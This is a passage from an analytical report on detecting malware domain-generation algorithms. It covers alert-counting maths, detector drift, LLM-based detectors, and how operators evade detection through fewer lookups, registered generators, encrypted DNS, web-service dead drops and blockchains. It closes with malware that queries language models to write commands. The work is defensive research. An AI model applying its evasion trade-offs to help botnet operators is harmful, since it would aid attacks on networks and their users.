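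Drichel and colleagues advise weighing many results together, and the same calculation supports this even for HotFlip, the attack their hardened detector handled worst. The detector caught about 4% of HotFlip's names, probably at a false alarm rate of around 0.5%. With 500 lookups, that gives an average of 20 alerts on an infected machine and 2.5 on a clean one. A rule that flags any machine with at least ten alerts would flag the infected machine more than 99% of the time and the clean one about 0.03% of the time.

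All these figures assume that alerts are independent, which is least realistic for clean machines. Suppose that 1 machine in 100 runs a program whose failed lookups look generated, and the detector flags 2% of those lookups. If it flags 0.08% of failed lookups on the other machines, the overall false alarm rate is still 0.1%. But in a network of 10,000 machines, the five-alert rule would wrongly flag about 98 machines a day, nearly all of them running that program. An analyst could investigate once and then exempt the program's lookups, and counting repeated names only once would also help, but the calculation leaves out the work that both take.

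Alerts on different infected machines are not independent either, because bots with the same seed compute the same list. If one day's names are hard to detect, they are hard to detect on all of those machines. The detection rates may also be wrong for a real network, since detectors trained on real failed lookups caught far more of CharBot's names.

### Why hiding a machine makes seizure easier

An operator who wants to hide machines from this kind of counting has to make each bot try fewer names, and that has a price. If a list contains N names, the operator registers R of them and each bot tries k at random, a bot's chance of making contact on a given day is roughly

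k × R ÷ N.

Each Conficker.C bot tried 500 names a day from a list of 50,000, so if the operator registered one name, a bot had a 1% chance of finding it that day. If each bot tried only 20 names, the chance would fall to 0.04%, and a bot would need 2,500 days on average to find its operator. The operator could restore the 1% chance by registering 25 names a day, or 9,125 a year instead of 365. At an assumed price of $10 a name, the annual bill would rise from $3,650 to about $91,000, and each extra registration would give investigators another lead.

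The operator could instead shorten the list to 2,000 names, which restores the 1% chance without any extra registrations. But then a defender could seize or block the whole list by handling 2,000 names a day, down from 50,000. At 20 names a day, the list would come to 7,300 a year, few enough for a registry or a security company to handle.

Lee and colleagues point out that an operator can evade a detector that monitors only failed lookups. If the generator produces very few names, the operator can register them all, so the bots make no failed lookups. However, the malware would then depend on a short, predictable list of domains, which is close to the fixed address that generators were meant to replace.

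The trade-off is also weaker when bots try names in a fixed order and stop at the first one that works. An operator can register a name near the top of the list, so that the bots make few failed lookups, and keep the rest in reserve. But once a defender blocks or seizes that name, the bots have to work down the list, and their failed lookups start to trigger alerts. Blocking names and counting alerts therefore work better together than either does alone.

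Until someone reverse-engineers the generator, defenders cannot seize or block its names in advance, and a quiet bot with evasive names has an advantage. The operator can easily get one name past a detector, but hiding a machine for months requires either registering more names or using a list that defenders can more easily take over.

### Language models as detectors

Large language models might change how much work evasion and retraining take, because they have already learned from text what words and names look like. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for DGA and DNS Exfiltration Detection*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge helps detection. They first asked a model without special training whether domain names were generated by malware. It was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

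They then fine-tuned four models on labelled names. The best was Llama 3, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They adjusted the equivalent of only 0.18% of those parameters. The model classified 98.6% of 100,000 names correctly. It recognised 99.1% of the legitimate names, so its false alarm rate was 0.9%, nine times the stricter rate used above. In a test of separate families, it caught only 52% of names from Virut, whose names are short.

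Llama 3 was only slightly more accurate than BERT, an older language model less than a hundredth of its size. On the full dataset, Sayed and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy for Llama 3 and 99.2% for BERT. BERT made about twice as many errors but processed 619 names a second, compared with 63 for Llama 3.

The fine-tuned model did not clearly beat simpler methods either. Sayed and colleagues compare it with an earlier detector that uses the frequencies of two- and three-letter sequences. On a dataset of 25 families, the simpler detector was 99.5% accurate and Llama 3 was 98.6% accurate. They attribute the gap mainly to the simpler detector having trained on more of the data. They also tested the model on families left out of its training, and give figures for both methods on nine of them. Llama 3 was ahead on four, tied on one and behind on four, including Simda, where it scored 80.5% against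 the simpler detector's 98.6%. None of the tests included CharBot or another evasive generator, so they do not show whether a language model would be harder to fool.

On a large network, Siemens recorded an average of about 144 failed lookups a second, so Llama 3 would need at least three copies running at once to keep up. The detector built by Lee and colleagues has a similar design to a language model but is much smaller. It processes about 27,500 names a second on one graphics card, so the same traffic would use about 0.5% of its capacity. In 2019 Peck and colleagues worried that larger models might be too slow and too costly to retrain. Neither problem is now much of an obstacle for a specialised model of this size.

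Companies can also pay to use a language model that someone else runs. *DomainLynx* (2024), which uses language models to find domains that imitate well-known brands, estimates that checking a million names costs $37.40 with Llama 3 70B, a larger version of the model, and $400 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. At those prices, checking every failed lookup at Siemens would have cost about $14,000 a month with Llama 3 70B and $149,000 with GPT-4o.

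A defender would not need to check every lookup, though, because a cheap detector could go first and pass on only the names it flags. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would pass on about 373,000 legitimate names a month, which would cost $14 to check with the Llama model and $149 with GPT-4o. Legitimate lookups are also repetitive, and judging each of the roughly 125,000 registered parts in the month of Aachen traffic once would have cost between $5 and $50. The running cost is therefore low enough, but it is still unclear whether the model would judge the flagged names accurately.

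A language model may be more useful for judging names in groups. *Gravity Falls* (2026) tested existing detectors on domains from text-message phishing campaigns. The detectors did best on random strings and much worse on joined words and on names built around a theme, such as a brand with a few random characters added. One detector's score fell from 0.91 on random strings to 0.04 or lower on the other kinds. A language model that inspected groups of these names identified a common theme, but the researchers describe this result as anecdotal.

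The idea suits the quiet bot that tries 20 names a day. Each of CharBot's names might pass as an ordinary typing error, but 20 misspelled websites from one machine in a day would look odd to anyone who saw the whole list. At the Llama price in *DomainLynx*, reading a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) from each of 10,000 machines would cost about $6 a day. None of these studies tested a language model on this task, but the approach would address the case where the operator's strategy is strongest, when there are too few names for counting alerts to work well.

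### Language models as generators

All three studies concern detection, and none measures how well a language model could generate domain names for malware to use. Still, the figures above suggest that the operator would gain little from putting a model inside the malware. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes, more than 600 times the size of DeepDGA. The malware could contact a model over the internet, but then it would depend on a fixed service that defenders could block.

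A large neural network may also produce different lists for the operator and some bots, because rounding differences between processors can change a character, and therefore the domain.

An operator could more easily use a language model in advance, to write a small generator or to produce a list of plausible names for the malware to carry. This would save some design work, but CharBot had already reduced that work to very little. The operator would still have to update the infected machines, register names and limit how many each bot tries.

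Defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do, because their most demanding steps still need skilled people. A model that could recover a generator from a malware sample in minutes would provide the labels for retraining and the list of names to block. It would also shorten the delay in defenders' response, which gives an evasive generator most of its value.

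## Whether retraining keeps pace with changing names

A detector can lose accuracy after a defender installs it, because new malware appears and people invent new kinds of website name. Researchers call this drift, and it determines how often a defender has to retrain the detector. Two large studies seem to disagree about how fast it happens. In 2024 Drichel and colleagues described their detectors as "remarkably time-robust", but in 2026 Lee and colleagues found that existing detectors "rapidly lose effectiveness".

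### Nine years of names

Lee and colleagues took generated names from DGArchive and legitimate names from the Alexa and Tranco lists of popular websites. They sorted both kinds by year from 2017 to 2025 and removed the domain endings. In their first experiment, they trained three neural detectors on each year's names separately, using 1.5 million of each kind, and tested them on every later year. They report that misses rose sharply as the gap between training and test years widened. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but deteriorated within a year or two, so Lee and colleagues conclude that yearly retraining brings "at best, short-lived improvements".

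The paper gives exact figures only for a second experiment, in which every detector was trained on all the names from 2017 to 2019. Each cell below shows the share of generated names missed, followed by the share of legitimate names wrongly flagged. The mixed network, which combines convolutional and LSTM layers, was one of the three detectors in the first experiment.

| Test year (years since training data ended) | LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues | Aachen residual network | Mixed network | Model of Lee and colleagues |
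|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (1) | 5.0% / 3.8% | 5.7% / 4.3% | 7.0% / 2.3% | 4.0% / 3.3% |
| 2021 (2) | 6.0% / 3.6% | 6.2% / 4.2% | 8.1% / 2.1% | 4.5% / 3.1% |
| 2022 (3) | 6.5% / 3.9% | 6.4% / 4.5% | 8.7% / 2.3% | 4.5% / 3.4% |
| 2023 (4) | 6.8% / 4.7% | 6.6% / 5.3% | 8.9% / 2.8% | 4.7% / 4.0% |
| 2024 (5) | 7.4% / 10.9% | 8.4% / 9.7% | 10.4% / 6.5% | 6.6% / 8.8% |
| 2025 (6) | 7.5% / 12.0% | 8.5% / 10.8% | 10.6% / 7.1% | 6.7% / 9.7% |

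Misses rose in every column, but by only two to four percentage points in five years. False alarms barely changed until 2023, then roughly doubled in one year. Since both kinds of error increased, a defender could not have reversed both increases by moving the threshold.

All the false alarm rates in the table are far too high for a large network. At a rate of 0.1%, the detectors would miss many more names from the start.

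### What pre-training adds

Lee and colleagues' model consists of two transformers, the type of network behind language models. One processes single characters and the other processes longer fragments. Each first trains on the three exercises described earlier, which use no labels, by reducing the sum of its errors across them.

The researchers then join the two outputs and add a small classifier that separates generated names from legitimate ones. They first train only the classifier. They then train the whole model, but with a learning rate for the transformers that is a hundredth of the classifier's, to preserve most of what the transformers learned about how names are built.

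Pre-training cut the share of generated names that the network missed from an average of 6.8% to 5.2% over the six test years, while false alarms hardly changed. But the pre-trained model's miss rate still rose about as fast as the older LSTM's. It increased by 2.7 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, compared with 2.6 for the LSTM and 3.6 for the mixed network. The pre-trained model outperformed the LSTM mainly because it started with a lower miss rate.

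Lee and colleagues also tested updating detectors each year, either by retraining from scratch on all the names collected so far or by making one training pass over the latest year's names. Both methods reduced the loss of accuracy, and the single pass generally worked better, even though their own model adjusted only its final classifier. These results favour retraining more than their first experiment did, probably because the detectors in that experiment were trained on one year's names without the older ones.

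However, they measured the benefit of updating by F1, which depends on the mix of legitimate and malware-generated names in the test. Legitimate names made up about half of the test names in 2020 but only one in twelve in 2024. An F1 score from 2024 is therefore a very poor measure of false alarms, the error that grew most.

### Seventeen months later, on another network

Drichel and colleagues trained their detector on failed lookups from Aachen's campus network up to November 2017 and on names from generators active by then. They tested it on the Siemens lookups from April 2019 and on names from the 46 generators that DGArchive lists for that month. At a false alarm rate of 0.73%, it caught more than 90% of the names from 37 of the 46. The detector still worked after 17 months, but the study includes no test on the same network after a shorter gap, so it cannot show how much accuracy the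 detector had lost.

*Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* does make that comparison, using only Siemens data. The Aachen residual network missed 0.02% of generated names after one month and 0.23% after 17 months. The whole increase came from four families absent from the older training data. The other families' new names were as easy to recognise as their old ones, because a generator keeps producing the same kind of name while its code stays the same.

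The false alarm rate also barely changed, rising from 0.21% to 0.22%. Moving a detector to another network raised the rate more than the passage of time did. A detector trained at the university had a false alarm rate of 0.47% at Siemens, about three times its usual rate at the university. The researchers recommend retraining when new generators appear, to limit misses, and as often as possible, to limit false alarms.

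That network used whole names, though, including the accidental cues that Drichel and Meyer later exposed. It caught about 90% or more of the names from Nymaim2, one of the four new families, while the 2024 detector, which used only the registered part, caught 11%.

The same detector's results on 27 families new to DGArchive vary just as widely. After hardening, it caught more than 90% of the names from 17 families, between 81% and 86% from another five, and between 0.3% and 34% from the last five (g01, Bigviktor, Nymaim2, QSnatch and Chaes). The average of 80.5% obscures how much the result depends on the infection. A company infected by one of the first 17 families would notice almost no drift, but if the infection were QSnatch, the detector would miss nine names in ten.

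### Where the two studies really differ

The more optimistic study, by Drichel and colleagues, had worse results on unfamiliar malware. Its detectors missed 24% of names from new families before hardening and about 19% after it. The pre-trained model of Lee and colleagues missed 14% of names from the 83 families that appeared only in its tests. The comparison is rough because Drichel and colleagues gave each family equal weight and Lee and colleagues tolerated far more false alarms. But both studies found that detectors catch most names from families absent from their training data and miss a substantial minority.

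The length of the gap explains some of the remaining difference. Lee and colleagues also found little drift in their first two test years, which come closest to a gap of 17 months. Between 2020 and 2021, misses rose by about one point or less for the detectors in the table, and false alarms fell slightly. The disagreement is over gaps of four years or more, which Drichel and colleagues did not test.

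The balance of the training data doesn't explain it either, because both studies trained on roughly equal numbers of generated and legitimate names. They differed more in how they counted legitimate names in the tests. Lee and colleagues counted each distinct name once a year, so a website that opened last month carried as much weight as one that had existed for a decade. Drichel and colleagues counted every failed lookup. Real traffic repeats the same harmless lookups, so a detector that handles those correctly will have a steady false alarm rate even if many rarer names are new.

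The source of the legitimate names matters even more. In 2018 Sivaguru, Choudhary and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of DGA Classifiers*, trained an LSTM network using legitimate names from the Alexa list and set it to flag 0.1% of such names in a test. Three weeks after the test, they ran it on a day of real traffic, keeping only lookups that had succeeded. It flagged 839,212 of 57.7 million distinct names, or 1.5%. Fewer than 1% of the flagged names were on lists of known generated names, and the researchers found many legitimate ones when they checked by hand, including addresses of content delivery networks and blogs.

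They then replaced the Alexa names in the training data with a million names from real traffic. The network now flagged 146,067 names, about a sixth as many as before, and still caught 5,623 of the known generated names, down from 6,068. Changing the source of legitimate names altered the number of alarms far more than the passage of 17 months did at Siemens.

### Legitimate names change too

About a third of the entries on a list of popular websites change within a year, according to a study that Lee and colleagues cite. They give the surge of names inspired by ChatGPT as an example of this change. Such names can cause false alarms in a malware detector, even though nobody chooses them to confuse it.

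The legitimate names that their model flagged included `hexieshaanxi`, which is Chinese written in Latin letters, and `jgpnis`, an abbreviation for the public transport company of the Serbian city of Niš. The model also had trouble with three-letter names, which contain too little information for it to classify them well. Some of these errors would occur without any drift, since Chinese names and abbreviations are not new. The errors become more frequent only if the lists contain more such names.

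Lee and colleagues attribute the rise in false alarms to new services and creative branding. Such changes should build up gradually, but the table shows a sudden jump in 2024. False alarms rose by roughly one point at most between 2020 and 2023, while about a third of the entries on the lists changed each year, and then by another four to six points in 2024.

A change in the data is a more plausible explanation for the jump in false alarms. Alexa closed its list in 2022. The dataset had 15.6 million distinct legitimate names that year, 4.7 million in 2023 and 1.9 million in 2024, so the later tests used a very different sample from the one the detectors had trained on. The timing does not fit perfectly, because the largest fall came a year before the jump. Lee and colleagues could test this explanation by running their detectors on names from Tranco alone in every year.

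### The 67 families of 2024

The number of families among the generated names jumps oddly in the same year, from 81 to 148. Other papers confirm that many of the 67 extra families were already in the archive. DGArchive held 88 families in 2020 and, according to *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information* (2022), 94 in May 2022. It held 111 when Drichel and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper, probably in late 2023. Lee and colleagues count 71, 80 and 81 for the same years. The archive held 151 families when Lee and colleagues used it, so it can have gained only about 40 after the count by Drichel and colleagues, and at least 27 of the 67 must have been there before 2024.

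The rest may not be new malware either. *Intercepting Hail Hydra* (Casino, Lykousas and colleagues, 2020) published a collection of names from 105 generators, a few of them built by researchers. It already included 12 of the 27 families that Drichel and colleagues treated as new, among them Nymaim2, QSnatch, Bigviktor and the old worm Mydoom. The date a family enters an archive depends on when an analyst takes a sample apart, which can be years after its author wrote the malware.

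This also casts doubt on the jump in missed names. The pre-trained model missed about 437,000 more names in 2024 than in 2023, while the number of generated names in the test grew by about a million. If the detector performed as well on the older families as before, the whole increase could have come from missing a little over 40% of the names from the newly counted families. That is a high rate, but several of the families Drichel and colleagues tested were even harder to detect.

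So the legitimate and the generated names both changed in 2024, at least partly for reasons unrelated to how people name websites or how criminals write malware. Lee and colleagues illustrate how briefly retraining helps with a detector trained on 2023 data, which then had to classify names from after this change. Their figures for 2020 to 2023 are a better guide to ordinary drift, and a defender who retrained every year or two would have lost very little in that period.

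### Adaptation or turnover

An arms race would also produce drift, but so would the ordinary replacement of old malware by new. The difference is easier to see if the overall miss rate M is written as an average over families,

M = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ,

where wᵢ is family i's share of the generated names and mᵢ is the share of its names that the detector misses. A change in M then has two parts:

change in M = Σ (change in wᵢ) × mᵢ + Σ wᵢ × (change in mᵢ)

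The first part grows when malware families whose names are hard to detect become more common, which can happen without anyone reacting to a detector. The second part grows when a family's own names become harder to detect, as they would if its author were adapting. In the 17-month test at Siemens, the second part was practically zero.

A change in mᵢ does not necessarily mean adaptation, because an operator can also change the seed. Sivaguru and colleagues tested their detectors on families whose seeds do not depend on the date, using seeds absent from the training data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, their best detector caught 76% of these names, compared with 98% of names from families whose seeds depend on the date. They suspect that different seeds produce different patterns of letters. But they did not report how the same detector performed on new names from the old seeds, and much of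 the gap comes from two families, Banjori and Simda, whose names may be hard to detect whatever the seed.

Lee and colleagues argue that attackers are adapting, and cite a map of how their model represents names. On the map, the distance between the centres of the generated and legitimate names shrank from 86.5 in 2017–2019 to 79.2 in 2020–2022 and 76.8 in 2023–2025. But the model had trained on the names from the first period, so it would separate those best even if attackers had not adapted. The remaining evidence is a 3% fall between the two later periods, and this type of map does not reliably preserve long distances. Changes in the legitimate names could also have caused the fall.

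Nymaim is a better candidate. In 2018 the best classifier of Sivaguru and colleagues detected most of the original generator's names and assigned 89% of them to the right family. Nymaim2, which joins words with a hyphen, as in `runtime-incorrect`, entered DGArchive between November 2017 and April 2019, soon after the first neural detectors appeared. An author who wanted to evade those detectors might have made this change, but it would also help against older statistical detectors or a person reading a log. The Aachen network that took whole names as input still caught nearly all of Nymaim2's output.

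Real traffic can be just as ambiguous. In the Siemens lookups of April 2019, the Aachen researchers found infected machines looking up Conficker names months before the malware was due to use them. They suggest that the archive's copy of the generator may contain an error, that the machines' clocks may have been wrong, or that someone may have modified Conficker to get around blocklists. Only the last would be adaptation, and it would be a response to blocklists rather than to neural networks.

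DGArchive alone is not enough to settle the question, because many of its generators may no longer be in use. In that month at Siemens, names from only six known families appeared, although the archive had 46 active ones. A modified generator also enters the archive only after an analyst has found it. It is sometimes added as a separate family, so a change by an existing author can look like turnover.

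Researchers would need a dated history of each generator to tell whether malware authors change it to evade detectors or for other reasons. The dates should reflect when the generator's samples first appeared, not when an analyst added it. Researchers could then train one detector without any version of a family and test it on the versions before and after each change. If the changes are unrelated to detectors, the new version should be harder to detect about half the time, and it would be harder in at least nine of ten families only about 1% of the time.

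Blocklists or takedowns could also produce such a result, so the history would have to include their dates. It would also help to compare malware that attacks companies, which are more likely to run neural detectors, with malware that attacks home devices. If detectors were driving the changes, the malware that attacks companies should have moved sooner towards names that are harder to detect.

Malware authors can also adapt by writing an entirely new family, which a comparison of versions would miss. Researchers could test for this by leaving each older family out of the training data in turn and measuring how many of its names the detector catches. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* ran this test on the network that reads whole names, which caught 97% of names from families it had not seen. Nobody has published the same test for the 2024 detector, so it is unclear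 whether it scored 76% on new families before hardening because recent generators are harder to detect or because it has always struggled with unfamiliar families.

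## Where attackers went instead of improving their generators

Some malware authors may have given up generators. The shortage of evasive generators would be a sign that the defence worked if detectors drove them to other methods, but it would be weak evidence about detectors if they left to avoid seizures or because something else was cheaper or easier. Most of the evidence comes from security companies, which have good data but also sell protection against the threats they count.

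### What each alternative hides

Each of the main alternatives removes some of the opportunities that a conventional generator gives defenders. In one of them, the registered generator, the operator runs a routine privately and registers every name it produces.

| Method | What a string-only detector on the network reads | Failed lookups | Can an analyst compute future names from a sample? | Who can shut it down |
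|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional generator | The generated names | Many | Yes | Registrars and registries |
| Messages on a web service | The name of a well-known service | Almost none | No | The service |
| Address on a public blockchain | The name of a blockchain service, and perhaps the control server's | Almost none | No | Nobody can delete the record |
| Conventional generator with encrypted DNS | Nothing | Many, but hidden | Yes | Registrars and registries |
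| Registered generator | The generated names | Almost none | No | Registrars and registries |

An operator who mainly wanted to evade string-only detectors would have little reason to choose a registered generator, because it leaves the generated names visible.

### Messages on ordinary web services

Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) examined data from 2021 and 2022 on more than 400 malware families and found that 25% used legitimate web services. Cloud storage was the most common kind, used by 43 families, followed by messaging applications such as Telegram, used by 30.

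Malware can use a public web service instead of a generator in two ways. The malware and its operator can exchange messages through a site such as GitHub without ever connecting directly. Or the malware can read the current address of its control server from a public page, called a dead drop, and then connect to it. The operators of Vidar, a program that steals data, posted addresses in profiles on the social network Mastodon, and those behind Astaroth hid theirs in YouTube comments.

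Among the families that used web services, 29% used them for full control and 24% for dead drops. That is about 7% and 6% of all families in the study, so at most 13% used a web service in place of a generator. The most common use was sending out stolen data, which does not replace a generator.

Recorded Future thinks the practice is probably growing but says a trend is hard to demonstrate. It cites a 2016 study by the security company Anomali, in which 9% of malware samples could use such services for control, and warns that this study counted samples rather than families. The 9% also covers only control, while the 25% covers every use of a web service. The figure for control alone in 2021 and 2022 is between 7% and 13%, so the two studies together show little or no growth.

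Recorded Future's list of motives includes takedowns and seizures of control servers, the wish to blend in with normal traffic, savings on hosting and registration fees, and easier setup. It also mentions that companies have become better at detecting unusual protocols and connections to known malicious domains. That describes blocklists and traffic monitoring, which are older than neural detectors and don't judge how a name looks.

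The reason for moving is clearer in the case of BlueDelta, a Russian state-sponsored group also known as APT28. Recorded Future reports that the group switched to Ngrok, a legitimate service that relays connections to a hidden machine, after efforts to take down its infrastructure.

### Blockchains and encrypted DNS

A public blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers copy and nobody can edit. An operator can encode the address of a control server in a transaction, and the malware can find it by looking up the latest transaction from the same account. If the police seize the server, the operator writes a new address for the price of a transaction fee. Google described this method in December 2021, when it sued the alleged operators of Glupteba, a botnet that used Bitcoin transactions to find backup servers.

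The obvious attraction is protection against seizure. But defenders who know the account can read each new address as soon as the bots can, and they can also block the websites through which most malware reads the ledger.

Encrypted DNS is much more closely related to name detection. Under DNS over HTTPS, an internet standard since 2018, a computer sends its lookups to a public provider inside an encrypted web connection. A detector on the company's network then can't detect the names or the failed lookups, although the provider still can. In July 2019, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 described an early case, a backdoor called Godlua. Its developers also stored control addresses on Pastebin and GitHub, so they apparently wanted several routes to the server rather than a solution to one particular problem.

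An operator could keep an old generator and hide all its names with encrypted DNS, which is perhaps the easiest way to evade a detector that looks only at the name itself. Encrypted DNS also defeats local blocklists and anyone reading the DNS logs, so even widespread use would not show which of these defences operators meant to evade. A company can respond by blocking the well-known public providers and forcing its machines to use its own DNS server.

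### Registering every name

Infoblox, a DNS security company, introduced the term "registered domain generation algorithm" in October 2023. In *RDGAs the new face of DGAs*, its researcher Wise described a shift towards this method and reported that some operators held more than 80,000 names at a time.

Conficker's operator could register one name out of 50,000, whereas the operator of a registered generator pays for every name. Defenders therefore have no unused names to worry about. But, as with Hancitor, they cannot compute the names and have to discover them one by one or infer the pattern from those already in use. Since every name works, the bots also produce almost no failed lookups, which Pleiades and FANCI depend on and which defenders could otherwise count to identify an infected machine.

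Hancitor shows how cheaply this could be done. One sample contained three domain names. An operator who registered three new names every day would need 1,095 a year. They would cost about $2,200 at $2 each, the price implied by Infoblox's estimate for one very large buyer. Registering one name a day would cost $730 a year.

The operator loses some resilience in exchange. Once defenders block the three names in a sample, the machines it infected cannot find a fourth. Infoblox's *Registered DGAs* explains why some malware authors accept this. They can encode the names to hide them from a simple search of the file, researchers cannot work out the generator from a sample, and each campaign infects some victims before anyone captures a sample. The method particularly suits loaders, programs whose only task is to install other malware, because a loader has usually done its job before defenders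 block its names.

None of those three reasons involves a detector that judges names. The same paper says that failed lookups make conventional generators easy to detect, which is the most direct link in these sources between detection and a change of method. But researchers have used failed lookups since at least 2012, without needing a neural network. Infoblox also infers the motive from the advantages and quotes no operators.

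The names suggest that operators were not very worried about detectors that look only at the name. One registered generator, used to promote weight-loss pills, produced names such as `h87e1mbm0u5f85.xyz`, which is about as conspicuous as the output of an arithmetic generator. The operator was already paying for each name and choosing it privately, and could have picked less conspicuous ones at no extra cost.

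Infoblox found ways to detect these generators. In 2018 it built a statistical model of Hancitor's names, which reuse letter sequences such as "di" and "ha", and combined it with the operators' registration habits. Infoblox says this let it block names before the campaigns using them began. Some operators weaken such early blocking by leaving names unused so they look established. Wise describes one who waited about three months before using them to deliver malware.

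### The case of Revolver Rabbit

Infoblox's best-known example, Revolver Rabbit, turned out to be something else. *Revolver Rabbit's Million-Dollar Masquerade* (July 2024) introduced an actor that had registered more than 500,000 names under the ending .bond, such as `yoga-classes-35904.bond` and `online-jobs-42681.bond`, at an estimated cost of over $1 million. Shortly before publication, the researchers had found the actor's domains in more than forty samples of XLoader, a program that steals data. Some of the domains served as decoys and others apparently as control servers. The full paper therefore called Revolver Rabbit "prolific and malicious".

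Infoblox later verified that Revolver Rabbit was an advertising network. The network told Infoblox that it drops names it no longer needs for a campaign. When Infoblox checked, the network was no longer actively using the names listed as control servers in several of the samples. Criminals may have picked up the abandoned names, but neither Infoblox nor the network could confirm this.

Infoblox detected over two million names from registered generators between October 2023 and April 2024, about 11,000 a day, and sorted them into roughly 52,000 groups. It had not established the purpose of most of them. The total counts automated registrations, and an unknown share of these were for malware. Advertisers, gambling sites and VPN companies also generate names in bulk, and the registrar Namecheap offers its customers a tool for doing so.

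*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a smaller and more specific figure, classing 7.9% of the phishing domains it studied as bulk registrations. Domains counted as bulk registrations only if their names were similar and they shared a registrar and a registration time, so the figure misses attackers who spread out their purchases or varied their names. The study describes the motive as maximising profit with minimal effort.

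### Four years of phishing by text message

Phishers use registered generators heavily because providers keep blocking their domains. *Gravity Falls* follows what was probably one group that sent fraudulent text messages to people in the United States from 2022 to 2025. The researchers, Wong and Hastings, started with messages that they and other volunteers had received, then searched DNS records for related domains. They sorted the names into four clusters, roughly one for each year, and tested four detectors on 3,000 names from each cluster.

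| Cluster | Names | Apparent purpose | Entropy | Exp0se | LSTM | DGAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats Cradle (2022) | 5 to 8 random letters | Finding responsive targets | 5.0% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 91.2% |
| Double Helix (2023) | Two dictionary words | Finding responsive targets | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Pandora's Box (2024) | Parcel delivery themes | Stealing passwords and identities | 6.9% | 39.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
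| Easy Rider (2025) | Road toll and government themes | Collecting fake fees and fines | 0.2% | 46.7% | 10.8% | 0.6% |

The percentages are detection rates. The entropy test measures how unpredictable a name's characters are. Exp0se applies fixed rules to unpredictability, consonants and length. The other two detectors are neural networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network called DGAD.

These results are better evidence about the four programs than about detectors in general. Several were old, and Wong and Hastings chose them partly because they were available. The LSTM missed almost all the random strings, which similar networks usually detect well, so its training or settings probably did not suit such short names. The published table also lacks false alarm rates, and a program that flags nearly half of the 2025 names would be of little use if it also flagged a third of legitimate ones.

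Still, this is a real group whose names changed in a way that defeated DGAD, a neural detector that had caught nine in ten of its earlier names. The first change, from random letters to words, is the most suggestive. The group sent people to fake CAPTCHA pages in both 2022 and 2023, apparently to find out who would respond, so a new kind of fraud cannot explain the change. The group may have wanted to evade detectors, or noticed that people are more willing to tap a link they can read.

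The later changes fit the second explanation better. A message about an unpaid toll is more convincing if the link mentions tolls, and the group added random characters to such names, presumably because it needed thousands of variants. This made the names easier for Exp0se to catch, and its detection rate rose from 1.5% to 46.7% in two years. A group testing its names against detectors would probably have avoided such a change, unless it was testing only against detectors like DGAD.

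The victims were also mostly private individuals on their own phones, outside the company networks where a string-only detector is likely to run. Wong and Hastings identify another defence that probably did affect the group. Apple's iMessage disabled links from unknown senders unless the recipient replied, and they think this pushed the attackers towards messages that invite a reply. The change directly reduced the number of people who could reach the phishing pages, and anyone with an iPhone could see how it worked.

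### How much malware still uses generators

If neural detectors had displaced conventional generators, those generators should have become rarer after 2016. Wise writes that they were less common in 2023 than five to seven years earlier, which would mean the decline began around the time neural detectors arrived. But she gives no numbers, and *Registered DGAs* stated a year later that conventional generators were "still the most popular choice for malware authors". Both can be true if conventional generators declined but remained more common than registered ones.

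More recent figures are hard to interpret. Infoblox counted more than 7.6 million new threat-related domains between August and November 2025 and attributed most of the activity to generators (*The DNS threat landscape December 2025*, 2025). It does not separate conventional generators from registered ones, and it attributes part of the 20% rise over the previous quarter to more customers using its product. Counting domains also gives generators more weight than programs with a fixed address.

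The sandbox study by Lever and colleagues shows how large that effect can be. Generators accounted for at least 44% of the distinct names, yet only 950,644 of the 26.8 million samples, or 3.5%, had more than five failed lookups. This threshold probably misses many Virut samples, which averaged only 1.8 names each. Dividing Virut's total number of names by that average gives about 1.4 million samples, and adding them all raises the share to no more than 9%. This figure still excludes generators that stayed idle or tried only a few names during the five-minute runs.

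Most malware therefore seems to have used other methods before neural detectors existed. Lever and colleagues found that about 32% of samples looked up at least one name from a dynamic DNS provider, which lets customers point a name at a new address whenever they like. Repeating the count of failed lookups on samples from 2025 would show whether generators have become less common since then.

Some malware, by contrast, has adopted generators. Bumblebee, a loader, relied on a fixed list of control domains until 2023, when its developers added a generator that produces 100 names. According to DomainTools, the developer of Octo, a banking trojan for Android phones, added one to a new version in 2024 after the original's source code leaked. EfficientIP's *DNS Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers four more examples in its chapter on generators active in 2025: BaitHook, Orchard, EconoMimics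 and Phobia.

Bumblebee is particularly informative because its developers made a fresh choice seven years after the first neural detector, and still chose random names such as `keoauupcj2n.life`, which such detectors usually catch most easily. The ease of blocking a fixed list explains that choice, while displacement and a wish to evade detectors do not.

The malware that dominated in 2025 suggests another reason why the use of generators may have declined. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* describes a market of rented malware and free, open-source tools, with Vidar leading among data stealers and AsyncRAT and Quasar among remote-control programs. A criminal who rents a data stealer wants passwords within minutes of infection, and has much less need for an infected machine that can still reach its operator a year later. Generators were most useful to people who owned large, long-lived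 botnets. If that business shrank, the use of generators would have declined with it, however well detectors worked.

### Malware that uses language models

Since 2025, some malware has contacted a large language model while running. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had moved from using AI for productivity to deploying such malware in real operations.

The clearest case is PromptSteal, which Google identified APT28 using in June 2025. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that its targets were Ukrainian. The program is disguised as an image generator. It prompts an open-source model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands that collect information about the computer, then runs them. The operator doesn't have to build those commands into the malware or send them from a control server. The model replaces only part of what a control server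 does, because the operator still needs somewhere to receive the stolen data.

*Google: Threat Actors Testing AI During Malware Execution* (Decipher, 2025) describes other malware that uses models to generate malicious scripts or obscure its own code. One example, PromptFlux, was still at an early stage. PromptLock also used a model to write its scripts. The security company ESET presented it in August 2025 as the first ransomware to use AI, but it turned out to be a prototype from New York University.

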